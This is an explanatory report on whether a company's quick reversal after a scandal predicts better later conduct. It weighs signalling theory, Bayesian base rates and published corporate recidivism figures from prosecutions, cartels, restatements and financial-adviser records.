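# Does a quick reversal after a scandal predict better conduct?

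## What counts as a reversal, and what counts as a repeat

When journalists, employees or regulators expose wrongdoing inside an organisation, its leaders often change course within days. They cancel the policy or pull the product, and promise to do better. Anyone who has to deal with the organisation afterwards must then estimate how likely another violation is, and decide whether the speed of the reversal changes that estimate.

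Lawyers and criminologists have long studied repeated misconduct by companies, which they call corporate recidivism, but reversals have had far less attention. Nearly all of the evidence concerns companies, most of them American, because companies leave public records such as settlements and corrected accounts, which charities and ministries mostly do not.

Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the US government's internal rules for charging companies, prosecutors treat a company's response to misconduct as evidence of whether it will prevent the next offence. They also consider its "quick recognition of the flaws" in its compliance programme (the internal system for preventing and detecting violations). The link between a company's response and its later conduct is an assumption of the policy, not a finding. When the Government Accountability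 Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's settlements with companies in *Corporate Crime* (2009), it found that the department had no measure of whether they worked.

A forecast of whether an organisation will offend again starts from the base rate, which is the share of comparable organisations that do so within a stated period. A quick reversal may then change that estimate. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how common quick reversals are among organisations that offend again and among those that do not.

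The base rate a forecaster needs is the share of offenders that repeat, but some published figures give the share of cases that involve a repeat offender. Lisa Monaco reported in *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2021) that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. To see how far the two shares can differ, suppose 100 companies each settle once, after which 99 stay clean and one settles 20 more times. Then 20 of the 120 settlements, or 17%, involve a company that had settled before, but the base rate is 1%.

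### Apology, reversal, remediation, verification

In an invented example, a newspaper shows on a Monday that a chain of car-repair shops has been billing customers for parts it never fitted. On Tuesday the chief executive apologises. By Friday the chain has cancelled the charges and begun paying refunds. Over the next eight months it scraps the bonus that managers earned on every part sold and makes mechanics photograph each part they fit. A year after the story, an outside firm sends test cars to forty shops without warning and publishes the bills.

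The apology is only a statement. Cancelling the charges is a reversal, the public withdrawal or undoing of the conduct that caused the scandal. Ending the bonus and requiring photographs is remediation, meaning changes to controls, people, incentives or structure that should stop the conduct from happening again. The test cars are outside verification, in which someone the company doesn't control checks whether the changes work. News reports tend to describe all these steps as the company "cleaning up".

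In the first week an observer can see only the apology and the reversal, because nothing else has happened yet. These are also the easy steps, since the refunds leave in place the bonus that led the shops to overbill.

Remediation can be slow for good reasons. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), lists what the Justice Department expects of remediation. The first item is an analysis of the misconduct's root causes, which takes more than a few days. The department also warns its prosecutors about the "paper program", compliance rules that a company has written down without giving anyone the staff or authority to apply them.

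### The legal and accounting vocabulary

Companies rarely go to trial, according to *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, so most criminal cases against them end in a negotiated agreement. A company that pleads guilty admits guilt and is convicted. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps to the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they file no charges while the company keeps to the terms, and the agreement usually doesn't go before a court. Prosecutors can also take no action against the company, which lawyers call a declination.

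Defenders of these agreements point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed after its conviction for destroying records about its client Enron, costing thousands of people their jobs. A DPA or NPA is supposed to reform the company without hurting people who did nothing wrong. Of 57 agreements whose terms GAO reviewed, 45 required a better compliance programme and 26 required a corporate monitor, an outsider whom the company pays to check its reforms and report on them to prosecutors. The agreements lasted from three months to five years.

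A company that completes its deferred prosecution agreement has not necessarily passed an independent test. GAO questioned twelve federal judges who had handled such cases. Ten had dismissed the charges after prosecutors or the monitor told them the company had complied, and did not report checking this themselves.

Accounting separates the same steps more clearly. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. *SEC staff issues statement on assessing materiality*, by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, describes two kinds. A "Big R" restatement is required when the error was material to the old accounts, meaning large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The company must announce that nobody should rely on those accounts and then reissue them. A "little r" restatement applies when the error was immaterial to the old accounts but would be material in the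 current year. The company may then correct the old figures in its current filing.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the board that oversees American auditors, defines a material weakness as a flaw in accounting controls that creates a "reasonable possibility" of a significant error going unnoticed. A company can therefore have a material weakness even if every figure it published is correct.

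Restating the accounts is a reversal and repairing the weakness is remediation, and a company can easily do one without the other. Auditors don't always verify the repairs. Under AS 2201, the auditor gives no opinion on a company's account of repairs it made after the date of its yearly self-assessment. The company can hire an auditor to report separately on whether a particular weakness still exists, but under PCAOB's *AS 6115* this is voluntary.

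### One history, several counts

Recurrence, or a repeat offence, is a later violation by the same organisation. Almost every word of that leaves room for a choice.

In the third year after the repair chain's scandal, a subsidiary that sells tyres pays a civil fine for dumping waste oil. In the seventh year, prosecutors charge the chain itself with billing for parts it never supplied, and the case is still open. A researcher who counts only proven violations of the same kind within five years finds no recurrence. Another, who counts any proven violation anywhere in the group, finds one. A third, who follows the group for ten years and also counts unproven accusations, finds two.

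The Justice Department has changed its position on whether an earlier offence must resemble the new one to count. In 2021 Monaco told prosecutors to assume at first that all earlier misconduct might matter, whether or not it resembled the new case. The law firm Jones Day compares two later policies in *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026). Under the 2025 policy of the department's Criminal Division, an earlier case weighed against leniency only if it was both similar and less than five years old. Under the department-wide policy of March 2026, meeting either condition is enough. A company facing a new bribery case would therefore be a recidivist under the 2026 policy, but not the 2025 one, if it had settled another bribery case eight years ago or a tax case three years ago.

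The dispute over cartels, in which competitors secretly fix prices or divide markets, shows how much a result can depend on definitions. In 2010 the economist John Connor argued that repeat offending by cartel members was common and rising fast. Three Justice Department officials, Barnett, Hammond and Werden, disputed this in *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011). As the law firm Hausfeld recounts in *99 Antitrust Problems Is Recidivism One*, the department's main complaint was that Connor's definition was too broad. Using its own definition, the department found "not even a single instance" of repeat offending in the United States between 1999 and 2009. *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026) makes much the same claim for the period up to the present.

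Both sides may have counted correctly. Under the enforcers' definition, a company reoffends only if it commits an offence after an authority has found an infringement or imposed a penalty. A company that joined five cartels at once, and was later found to have taken part in all five, therefore has no repeat offences. The enforcers seem right to require this order when the question is about conduct after a correction, because an offence already under way cannot show that a later correction failed. However, their count covers only the United States, and cartels often cross borders.

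Corporate structure also makes it harder to say whether a company has offended before. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, which Justia reproduces in *Determining the Fine*, only its own record counts against a separately managed line of business. The Justice Department's charging rules let prosecutors also consider the records of parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, with less weight for remote ones, so one company can have a history when prosecutors decide on charges and none when a judge sets the fine. Raw counts of settlements are even more misleading, because a parent and its subsidiaries may sign separate settlements for the same conduct. Alexander (2015), in *The evolution of corporate criminal settlements*, found that prosecutors made twenty foreign-bribery settlements in 2010 with seven public companies and their affiliates. Counting each settlement as a new offence could add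 as many as thirteen false repeats.

The number of repeats found also depends on how long companies are followed. Of the 152 DPAs and NPAs that GAO identified, it knew of one company that prosecutors had charged for breaking its terms and two whose agreements they had extended. This low failure count covers only the life of the agreements, when a company has most reason to behave. Department officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to follow companies afterwards.

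Researchers must also decide whether to count accusations or only proven violations, and both choices have drawbacks. Counting only convictions leaves out every case resolved through a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement, while counting accusations includes some false ones, which large companies attract more of. Even a proven offence may be the work of one employee who evaded the rules, and an official at one company told GAO that such a case should not count against the whole firm.

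### Detected misconduct and actual misconduct

All of these counts come from records, which include only the misconduct that somebody detected. Criminologists can check police figures for street crime against surveys of victims. Alexander observes that there is little documentation of how often corporate crime occurs. Many victims of a price-fixing cartel never learn that they overpaid.

Violations are more likely to be detected at some companies than at others, so the records not only understate recurrence but can also rank companies wrongly. Suppose that 40 of every 100 companies offend again in each of two groups, and that regulators catch half of the offenders in the group they watch closely and a quarter in the other. For every 100 companies, the records will list 20 repeat offenders in the first group and 10 in the second, and the closely watched companies will look twice as bad even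 though both groups behaved the same. Scandals and monitors both bring scrutiny. A company with good internal controls also finds more of its own violations, and if it reports them, its record gets longer. The Department of Justice accepts this point and tells prosecutors to give credit for prompt self-reports, even from companies with earlier settlements.

The records are also incomplete for publicly known cases. In 2008 the department gave Congress 76 agreements from a period of about five years, but GAO later counted 99.

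### Companies that differed from the start

A selection effect is a misleading difference that arises because the groups being compared already differed before the correction. In corporate enforcement, much of the sorting is deliberate. Prosecutors steer grave offences and companies with a history towards deferred prosecution agreements or prosecution, and milder cases with more remedial work towards non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) or no charge. If companies reoffend less after NPAs than after guilty pleas, the difference at least partly reflects that sorting. The department favours monitors where a company's controls are weak or untested, so companies with monitors start out worse and may look worse years later even if the monitor helped.

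One company official told GAO that a firm may commit to reform before it signs any agreement, in which case the agreement gets credit for changes it did not cause.

If careful companies both reverse quickly and stay out of trouble, then speed predicts good conduct without causing it, which is enough for a forecaster. But speed adds nothing if it only reflects facts the forecaster already has, such as how serious the offence was. Its predictive value may also fall once companies learn that a quick reversal brings leniency, because careless companies then have a reason to reverse quickly too.

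### Speed and its neighbours

Few studies record the time from exposure to reversal and then follow the company for years. Researchers have more often measured whether the company acted before anyone forced it to, how much it repaired, or whether an outsider kept watch. This report relies partly on those measures, but each is an imperfect substitute for speed, since a company may reverse in a day because a regulator set that deadline, or take a year because it is still looking for the cause.

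Official incentives tie speed to other measures of a company's response. Under the 2026 policy that Jones Day describes, a company escapes prosecution if it reports its own misconduct voluntarily and reasonably promptly, cooperates fully, remediates in good time and has no aggravating circumstances, such as a relevant record. If such companies later offended less often, that alone wouldn't show whether their speed had anything to do with it. The policy does separate speed from willingness in one situation. A company whose whistleblower has already gone to the department can still qualify if it reports the misconduct itself as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's complaint. That company acted quickly, but it may have come forward only because it guessed that the department already knew.

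## Why a quick reversal might, or might not, be informative

A company that owns up only because it expects investigators to find out behaves, for a while, just as a conscientious company would. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to see a step that a company with no intention of changing would avoid.

### Steps that any company can copy

Economists call such a step a signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a signal succeeds. In his example, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. A unit of education, counting effort and time as well as money, costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else.

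Suppose the level is 1.5 units. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, and so does not enrol, while a more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, and does. The employer can then infer productivity from education, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If the level is half a unit, everyone gains by enrolling, and the employer learns nothing about who is more productive. Any level between 1 and 2 separates the groups, but no level would separate them if education cost both the same.

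The car-repair chain's refunds in the earlier example resemble the half unit of education. They cost a chain that plans to keep overbilling about as much as one that plans to stop, and either would pay them to save its business. Scrapping the bonus on parts is harder to copy, because a chain that plans to keep overbilling would lose the scheme that brought in the money, whereas one that plans to stop no longer wants it.

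An apology can be informative even if it costs every firm the same, provided trustworthy firms gain more from it. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) models a customer who has had bad service and can't tell whether the firm is untrustworthy or was unlucky. The firm apologises if the profit it expects from keeping the customer exceeds the cost of the apology. A trustworthy firm can expect to keep the customer longer, because repeated dealings eventually expose an untrustworthy one. It may therefore be willing to pay for an apology that an untrustworthy firm would skip. If apologies cost nothing, every firm apologises, and an apology gives customers no reason to change their minds.

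Halperin and colleagues tested the model on 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had run late. An emailed apology alone had little effect on what riders spent later, and over three months the effect was, if anything, negative. Adding a $5 coupon raised spending, but a coupon with no apology did about as well, so some riders may simply have liked the discount. A coupon sent just after a late trip worked better than one sent at a random time, which supports the signalling account. The experiment measured whether customers came back, not whether later trips ran on time.

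A signal of remorse can stop being informative when it becomes less risky to send. Some laws stop courts from using an apology as evidence against the person who made it. In the model in *Why do apology laws fail* (2021), this protection leads more insincere people to apologise, so plaintiffs reject more apologies and settle less often. *Don't Say You're Sorry Unless You Mean It* (Mungan, 2011) proposes legal procedures that put a price on apologising, so that only the truly remorseful would do it. The Justice Department's rewards for timely remediation do the opposite, because they give companies a reason to act quickly even without remorse.

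Outside pressure also makes companies with bad intentions more likely to copy the reversals of better ones, because they would lose more by holding out. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied violations of shareholders' rights and other governance rules in Russia between 1999 and 2002. They found that coverage in the British and American press made a company more likely to reverse a violation. Since the worst violations attract both more coverage and more reaction, they also looked at coverage that arose because one investment fund, Hermitage, held shares in the company and lobbied journalists about it, and the effect remained. Zingales, in a summary also called *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, estimates that each additional article in the *Financial Times* or *Wall Street Journal* raised the probability of a reversal by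 five percentage points. A reversal that depends on which investor owned the shares is weak evidence about the company's character.

### How far a sign should move an estimate

Bayes' rule turns this argument into arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

odds of a repeat after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Doctors interpret test results this way, and a likelihood ratio of 1 is uninformative, as *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* explains.

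In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 companies caught in a scandal will offend again. Of those 300, 60% reverse quickly, compared with 70% of the other companies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60/70, or 0.86. Only 20% of the companies that will reoffend take a costly step, such as closing a profitable line of business, compared with 50% of the others, a ratio of 0.40.

| What the observer sees | Future repeaters | Others | Chance of a repeat |
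|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reversal | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| No fast reversal | 120 | 210 | 36% |
| Costly step | 60 | 350 | 15% |
| No costly step | 240 | 350 | 41% |

The fast reversal lowers the estimate from 30% to about 27%, which would rarely change anyone's decision. The costly step lowers it from 30% to about 15%. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale for medical tests, on which the fast reversal's ratio of 0.86 brings a "minimal" decrease and even the costly step's 0.40 brings only a "small" one. The size of the drop also depends on the starting estimate. If only 5% of companies offended again, the costly step would lower the estimate by three percentage points, to 2%.

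Multiplying the two ratios gives about a 13% chance of a repeat for a company that does both things. That is correct only if, among future repeaters and among the rest, companies that reverse quickly are no more likely than others to take the costly step. Suppose instead that every company that takes the costly step has also reversed quickly. Then the reversal adds no information to the costly step, and the estimate stays at 15%. Of the 260 companies that reversed quickly but took no costly step, 120 will offend again. That is 46%, compared with 36% of companies that never reversed quickly. On these assumptions, a fast reversal is mildly reassuring in the first week but becomes a bad sign if no costly step follows.

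When almost every company takes a step, failing to take it is more informative than taking it. In *Japan's corporate scandals reconsidered*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, the law professor Gen Goto describes how Japanese companies caught in scandals now customarily appoint a "third-party committee" to investigate them. Even a delay draws criticism, and critics accuse some committees of rubber-stamping the company's story. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of future repeaters and 98% of other companies appoint a committee. If the estimated chance of a repeat was 30%, an appointment would lower it only to 29%, but a failure to appoint would raise it to 52%.

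### What speed may reveal

Speed could still be a sign of how a company works internally. Before leaders can reverse a practice, they have to hear what happened and believe it. If complaints reach executives, and they don't spend a month disputing the figures in press reports, the company already has part of what it needs to catch the next problem. A fast reversal also leaves less time for harm, which matters to the victims whether or not it predicts better conduct.

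A quick reversal can be a credible signal because a bad company may have more to lose by making it than a good one. In the first days after exposure, nobody knows whether the story will grow or fade. A company that withdraws at once gives up the chance to keep the practice if the story fades, which matters most to a company that wants to keep it. If the company also admits fault, plaintiffs may be able to use the admission in court, and that risk is greater for a company with more to hide. Once the coverage has become unbearable, a company gains nothing by waiting, so reversing is little harder for a bad company than for a good one. The number of days may therefore matter less than how much pressure had built up before the company reversed.

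People seem inclined to give credit for speed without such reasoning. In *How quick decisions illuminate moral character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro report two experiments in which observers judged people especially favourably for quickly reaching a moral decision and especially harshly for quickly reaching an immoral one. The effect may depend on the kind of act. According to *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, a person who helps without weighing the cost seems more trustworthy, but a person who punishes that way does not. Dismissing a manager on the day of the exposé looks more like punishing than helping. A company's decision also passes through lawyers and a board, so a quick one may show only that the company had prepared for bad publicity.

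Reversing quickly also has drawbacks. A chain that reverses on Friday can't yet know whether the overbilling came from the bonus, from faulty software or from a few managers, so it may fix the wrong thing. Leaders may also reverse mainly to end the news coverage. If the coverage does end, so does much of the pressure to look for the cause, which could make a repeat more likely.

Companies can reverse course fastest when the problem is easy, which can create a selection effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 companies have an easy problem and 100 have a hard one. Of those with an easy problem, 80 reverse quickly, and 10% of both the quick and the slow companies offend again. Of those with a hard problem, 20 reverse quickly, and 40% of both the quick and the slow companies offend again. Overall, 16% of the quick companies and 34% of the slow ones offend again, but only because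 the quick companies more often had an easy problem.

### Reform on paper and regained trust

The "paper program" that the Justice Department warns its prosecutors about is an example of what management scholars call decoupling, which means adopting formal policies without changing daily practice. The idea goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep everyday work separate. The repair chain would be decoupled if its mechanics photographed every part but nobody looked at the photographs, and managers were still promoted for selling parts. An outsider who read the new rules would find them thorough. Decoupling is a problem for signalling because it lets a bad company appear to make a major sacrifice while giving up little.

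Pfarrer, DeCelles and colleagues (2008), in *After the Fall*, discuss decoupling within a broader model of how organisations recover from scandal. They propose four stages, each with a question that the public and other interested groups want answered:

1. In discovery, they ask what happened. The organisation can disclose the facts and cooperate with investigators.
2. In explanation, they ask why it happened. The organisation can admit fault and apologise.
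3. In penance, they ask how it should be punished. The organisation can accept the penalty without a fight.
4. In rehabilitation, they ask what has changed. The organisation can replace managers, alter rewards and rewrite its rules, and its public claims should match what it does inside.

An organisation can work on several stages at once, but Pfarrer and colleagues think it is unlikely to complete more than one at a time, because people can't judge a punishment before they know the facts. So a reversal in the first week may come before the public has settled what happened.

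The outcome in Pfarrer and colleagues' model is legitimacy, a general perception that the organisation's actions are appropriate. A company can have either legitimacy or better conduct without the other. The model also assumes that delay at any stage hurts the organisation's chances of regaining legitimacy, so it isn't evidence that speed helps. In some of the research they cite, organisations that disclose their own wrongdoing often suffer less damage to their reputation than those that others expose, which gives bad companies a motive to imitate good ones.

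One answer to the worry about imitation is that people watch an organisation closely after a scandal, so any gap between its promises and its practice will probably come out, and it will then have to start again with less trust. More recent work gives reason to doubt that this happens reliably. In the University of Groningen's *How to recover from a scandal* (2022), Guido Berends reports that companies can regain their reputation through cheap actions in the right order. A company that has polluted, for instance, first forms a tie with a respected environmental group, waits, and then announces improvements. The public finds the same announcement insincere if it comes before the tie. Berends warns that this sequence restores reputation without necessarily bringing substantive change. If so, a company that waits before claiming to have reformed may just be well advised, and its delay is no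 better a guarantee of good conduct than a quick reversal would be.

### Who punishes a first scandal

Whether a company makes a real effort to fix what went wrong depends partly on how much the scandal hurts it. Akimov, Morita and Omura, in *When scandal doesn't hurt enough*, examined 895 scandals at 319 Japanese companies between 1995 and 2018. Customers reacted at once, and profitability fell, but their reaction weakened as a company's scandals accumulated. Investors, by contrast, hardly responded to a single scandal, and demanded a higher return only when a company had several within a fairly short time.

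Other Japanese evidence complicates the finding that investors tolerate a first scandal. Omura, in *Sign and Cost of Corporate Scandals*, the final report of a related research project, found no statistically significant link between media reports of misconduct and a company's cost of funding. Yet Tanimura and Okamoto (2013), in *Reputational Penalties in Japan*, found that companies implicated in scandals lost a significant part of their market value, and that the average loss was larger than in American studies. These results can all be true. A share price falls when investors expect lower profits, for example because customers are leaving, even if they think the company is no riskier than before. The finding about first scandals is therefore best read as applying only to the return investors require.

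Akimov and colleagues infer that the delayed response may weaken the incentive to improve governance after a first scandal. A company that expects its customers to return and its investors to react little has little reason to spend money on more than a reversal. A penalty that falls only on repeat offenders ought to make a company especially careful after its first scandal, but this deterrent is weaker in Japan, where many companies rely so heavily on borrowing that a higher return on shares adds little to their total cost of finance. Customers also punish later scandals less, contrary to Pfarrer and colleagues' prediction that each repeated offence makes recovery slower and less likely.

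The study tracked financial consequences, so it can't show that lenient investors cause more misconduct, but it does help in interpreting a correction. When a first scandal brings little lasting penalty, few companies will pay for expensive remediation just for show, so a company that does reveals more about its intentions than one that does the same under threat of ruin.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

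Signalling works only if the companies that gave the reassuring sign turn out to behave better, as observers expected. *Signalling theory and equilibrium in strategic management research* found that most studies of company strategy that use the theory have not made full use of this idea. Studies that follow companies after a correction can check whether those that gave the sign behave better, and the arguments above imply different results.

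If companies reverse quickly because they have good internal reporting, they should go on to offend less than slower companies whose problems were equally serious and equally hard to fix. If the quick reversals come mostly from outside pressure or easy problems, that difference should shrink towards zero once researchers control for both. Studies of how quickly companies repair their accounting controls come closest to testing this.

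In theory, giving up something that only a future offender would miss, such as a bonus that rewards overbilling, should predict better conduct than paying a fine of the same size. Thoroughness should matter most for later violations of the same kind, because remediation targets a particular cause. Fixing a company's billing, for example, does not improve how it disposes of waste oil. If decoupling is common, meaning that companies often adopt formal policies without changing what they do, the length and quality of a written compliance programme will predict very little.

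Companies that act before anyone forces them should behave better later than companies that wait for an order, but this advantage should shrink as greater rewards for coming forward draw in less willing companies. Outside verification should help observers most where companies can most easily announce a policy without following it, and it may also change the conduct it checks. If a monitor leads a company to reform, the improvement should last after the monitor leaves, whereas violations should return if the company behaved only while it was watched. Randomly assigned inspections offer the clearest test of whether checking changes conduct, because a company's record doesn't affect whether it is inspected.

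## How often companies offend again

All of these predictions are about whether companies reoffend more or less often than the base rate. Published rates of repeat offending range from 1% to 38%, mostly because researchers defined a repeat differently, followed different groups, and followed them for different lengths of time. None of these figures separates organisations that reversed quickly from those that didn't, so they can provide a base rate but can't show whether a quick reversal predicts better conduct.

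### Public companies that faced prosecution twice

Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* provides the most useful base rate for large companies. Of the 272 publicly traded companies it counts as federally prosecuted between 2001 and 2018, 51, or 18.7%, were prosecuted more than once. The paper treats deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements as prosecutions, and traces subsidiaries to their parents. It also merges cases that settled within a year of each other and concerned the same wrongdoing. The merging removed 24 apparent repeats and reduced the number of prosecutions from 384 to 348.

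The 18.7% is a share of companies, but the same data can also be used to calculate shares of prosecutions. The 221 companies with a single case account for 221 prosecutions, and the 51 companies with more than one account for the other 127. Subtracting those 51 companies' first cases leaves 76 prosecutions, or 22% of the total, in which the company had already been prosecuted. Including the first cases raises the share to 36%.

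A repeat in this count can be any later federal crime. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted helping to launder money for drug cartels and signed a deferred prosecution agreement. It later signed two more agreements, one over fraud in currency trading and one over helping American clients evade taxes. Both count as repeats, although neither was for money laundering.

A company's second case may also concern conduct from before its first settlement, because prosecutors can take years to bring a case. A company can therefore reform completely after the first settlement and still face a second. This makes 18.7% too high for a forecaster who wants to know whether corrections work.

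### Settlements that involve an earlier offender

The best-known figure comes from the advocacy group Public Citizen. In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, Claypool (2019) found 38 corporations that had faced a new federal criminal case of any kind after signing a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. These corporations had signed 78 of the 535 such agreements the Justice Department had made since 1992, or 15%. Public Citizen still cited the 15% figure in 2025, in *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*.

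That 15% is a share of agreements, and it includes each repeater's first one. Without those 38 first agreements, 40 of the 78 remain, so only 7.5% of all agreements went to a company that already had one. The share of companies that faced a new case after signing an agreement is harder to find, but it is at least 7.7%. The other 457 agreements involved at most 457 companies, so with the 38 repeaters, at most 495 companies signed one. The total includes 81 agreements with Swiss banks that came forward under a single programme about undeclared American accounts. Leaving them out raises the minimum to about 9%.

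Claypool found that twelve of the 38 faced the new case before an earlier agreement had expired, and another nine within eighteen months of its end. Yet the department had formally penalised companies for breaking their promise to obey the law in only seven of the 535 agreements, extending four and prosecuting over three. Counting only official breaches would put the rate of repeat offending at about 1%.

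Monaco's figure of 10% to 20% is also a share of settlements. She didn't give either of the counts used to calculate it, specify a period beyond "recently", or define a "significant" settlement.

Such a share can be far above the base rate, as in the earlier example of 100 companies, and it can change even when past offenders behave no differently. Suppose that 200 companies have a record at the start of a year. Prosecutors catch 20 of them again that year, which is 10%, and catch another 80 companies for the first time. Of these 100 offenders, 20% have a record. If a staff shortage had meant that prosecutors caught the same 20 past offenders but only 20 new ones, the share with a record would have been 50%, with no change in how past offenders behaved.

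Lund and Sarin found that the share of prosecutions involving repeat offenders rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011, and reached 50% in 2015. They accept that the share had to grow in the early years, when few companies had had time to acquire a record, but they think the later rise reflects more reoffending. They may be right, but the number of prosecutions fell over the same years, and a fall in first-time cases would raise the share even if the number of repeat cases stayed the same.

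The denominator has varied considerably in more recent years. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* reports 83 corporate settlements, guilty pleas and public declinations by the Justice Department in 2023, 104 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. If 15 of them had involved earlier offenders every year, the share would have gone from 18% to 14%, then to 20%. Changes in the department's workload could therefore account for most of Monaco's range.

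### The same offence again

*How Big Is the Risk of FCPA Recidivism?* (2021), in the trade publication Today's General Counsel, listed 13 repeat offenders (5.4%) among the 240 companies that American authorities had pursued under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which bans bribing foreign officials. Each of the 13 had faced exactly two cases.

By the end of 2022, the number of companies with more than one FCPA settlement had grown to about 20, according to the lawyers McBride and Fetzer, who noted that the engineering company ABB had become the first with three. If the total number of companies had changed little, the rate was then about 8%. One of the additions was the pipe maker Tenaris, which was among the 227 companies in the 2021 count that had not repeated. According to Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of these cases, Tenaris settled in 2011 over misconduct in Uzbekistan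 and again in June 2022 over contracts in Brazil.

Counts of repeat offenders have become less informative since 2025. A presidential order paused enforcement of the foreign-bribery law that February. The Justice Department then dropped about half of its open foreign-bribery investigations and ended at least four deferred prosecution agreements early, according to Paul, Weiss. A past offender whose investigation was dropped will never be counted as a repeat offender, even if it did bribe again. If the rate of repeat bribery seems to fall in the next few years, it may be because prosecutors investigated fewer cases.

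European figures show how much the choice between the rival definitions of a repeat cartel offence matters. In work that FREE Policy Briefs summarise, the economist Catarina Marvão sorted the 510 cartel members that the European Commission fined between 1998 and 2014 in three ways:

- The Commission had fined 89 of them, or 17%, for more than one cartel.
- Ten, or 2%, had started a cartel after an investigation into another.
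- Five, or 1%, had started a cartel after a fine for another.

The pattern is similar in the United States. In a preliminary count for 1961 to 2013, 113 companies had more than one offence, but only 14 had offended again after an investigation.

Roughly eight in nine of the European companies that look like repeat offenders had not started a new cartel after getting caught. But the strict count probably misses some real repeats, because cartels are secret and can run for years. A company fined in 2012 that joined a new cartel in 2013 would almost certainly not have been detected by 2014.

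A merger can make a company count as a repeat offender without any new offence. Connor (2010), in *Recidivism Revealed*, studied 389 companies that he classed as repeat offenders in international price-fixing over twenty years. According to Hausfeld, his definition attributes a company's violations to any business that later buys it or merges with it. A company with no violations of its own would therefore become a repeat offender by buying two former cartel members. Levenstein, Marvão and Suslow (2015), in *Serial Collusion in Context*, ask whether repeat offences reflect the firm or its industry. If some markets are more prone to cartels, competitors' records may be as useful as a company's own for predicting whether it will offend again.

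### Accounts that need correcting again

The highest rate comes from accounting. In *Empirical evidence on repeat restatements*, Files, Sharp and Thompson (2014) found that 38% of the restating companies in their sample restated at least twice between 2002 and 2008. Of those, 31% restated three or more times, which is about 12% of the whole sample.

A second restatement is often not a second offence. Some restatements correct honest mistakes. Files and colleagues also found that companies often restated the same financial years more than once because the first correction was incomplete or wrong. These overlapping restatements were more common when managers were also dealing with other problems, such as weak internal controls or closing down a business. The 38% is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies return to misreporting. It is still more relevant to quick reversals than any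 other count here because it includes cases where the first correction was incomplete, although it also includes new errors in later years.

Companies that had restated their accounts once were more likely to do so again if their auditor was not one of the few very large international firms, or if their accounting had been of lower quality beforehand. They were less likely to restate again if they had changed auditors after the misstated period ended but before announcing the restatement. A new auditor has no earlier approval of the accounts to defend, so it may search them more thoroughly and find all the errors the first time. But companies that change auditors at that point may also take the problem more seriously, which could itself explain why they restate again less often.

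Later restatements tended to be less severe than the first, but share prices fell by similar amounts at the first, second and third announcements. Investors therefore didn't treat the later ones as minor corrections.

### Financial advisers, one by one

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) is a much larger study that follows individuals. It covers about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. An adviser's public file can contain 23 kinds of entry, and the study counts six as misconduct. These include customer complaints that ended in a payment, final rulings by regulators or criminal courts, and departures from a job after allegations. About 7% of advisers had at least one entry of these six kinds.

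Egan and colleagues report that roughly one third of advisers with a misconduct record are repeat offenders, in the abstracts of both the earlier version of their paper and the version published in 2019. In the body of the earlier version, they give 27% of currently registered advisers with a record, which is the safer figure because the group it covers is specified. If misconduct were spread randomly across advisers, only about 2% would have a second entry.

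Egan and colleagues also found that the risk falls with time. In the year after an offence, 11% of advisers had another. This fell to about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, compared with 0.6% a year for advisers in general. One bad episode can produce complaints in successive years, which probably inflates the early figures, but that can't easily explain why the risk was still more than double the average in the ninth year. A forecaster should lower the estimate with each clean year, but not all the way to the average, even after eight.

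Misconduct rates differ persistently among the firms that employ these advisers. Nearly one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. If a firm's share of advisers with new misconduct was one percentage point higher in one year, its share the next year was about a third of a point higher, after adjusting for features such as the firm's size and the states where it worked. Rates of new misconduct were 37% higher at firms whose owners or executives had misconduct records themselves.

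Hiring is part of the reason. About half of advisers left their firm in the year after misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers, but 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to go to firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. If misconduct were counted by firm, the first employer would appear to have improved, even though part of the risk to customers had moved to another firm.

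### Why an average would mean nothing

| Source | Repeaters | Out of | Period | What counts as a repeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lund and Sarin | 51 | 272 public companies | 2001–2018 | A second federal prosecution, any offence | 18.7% |
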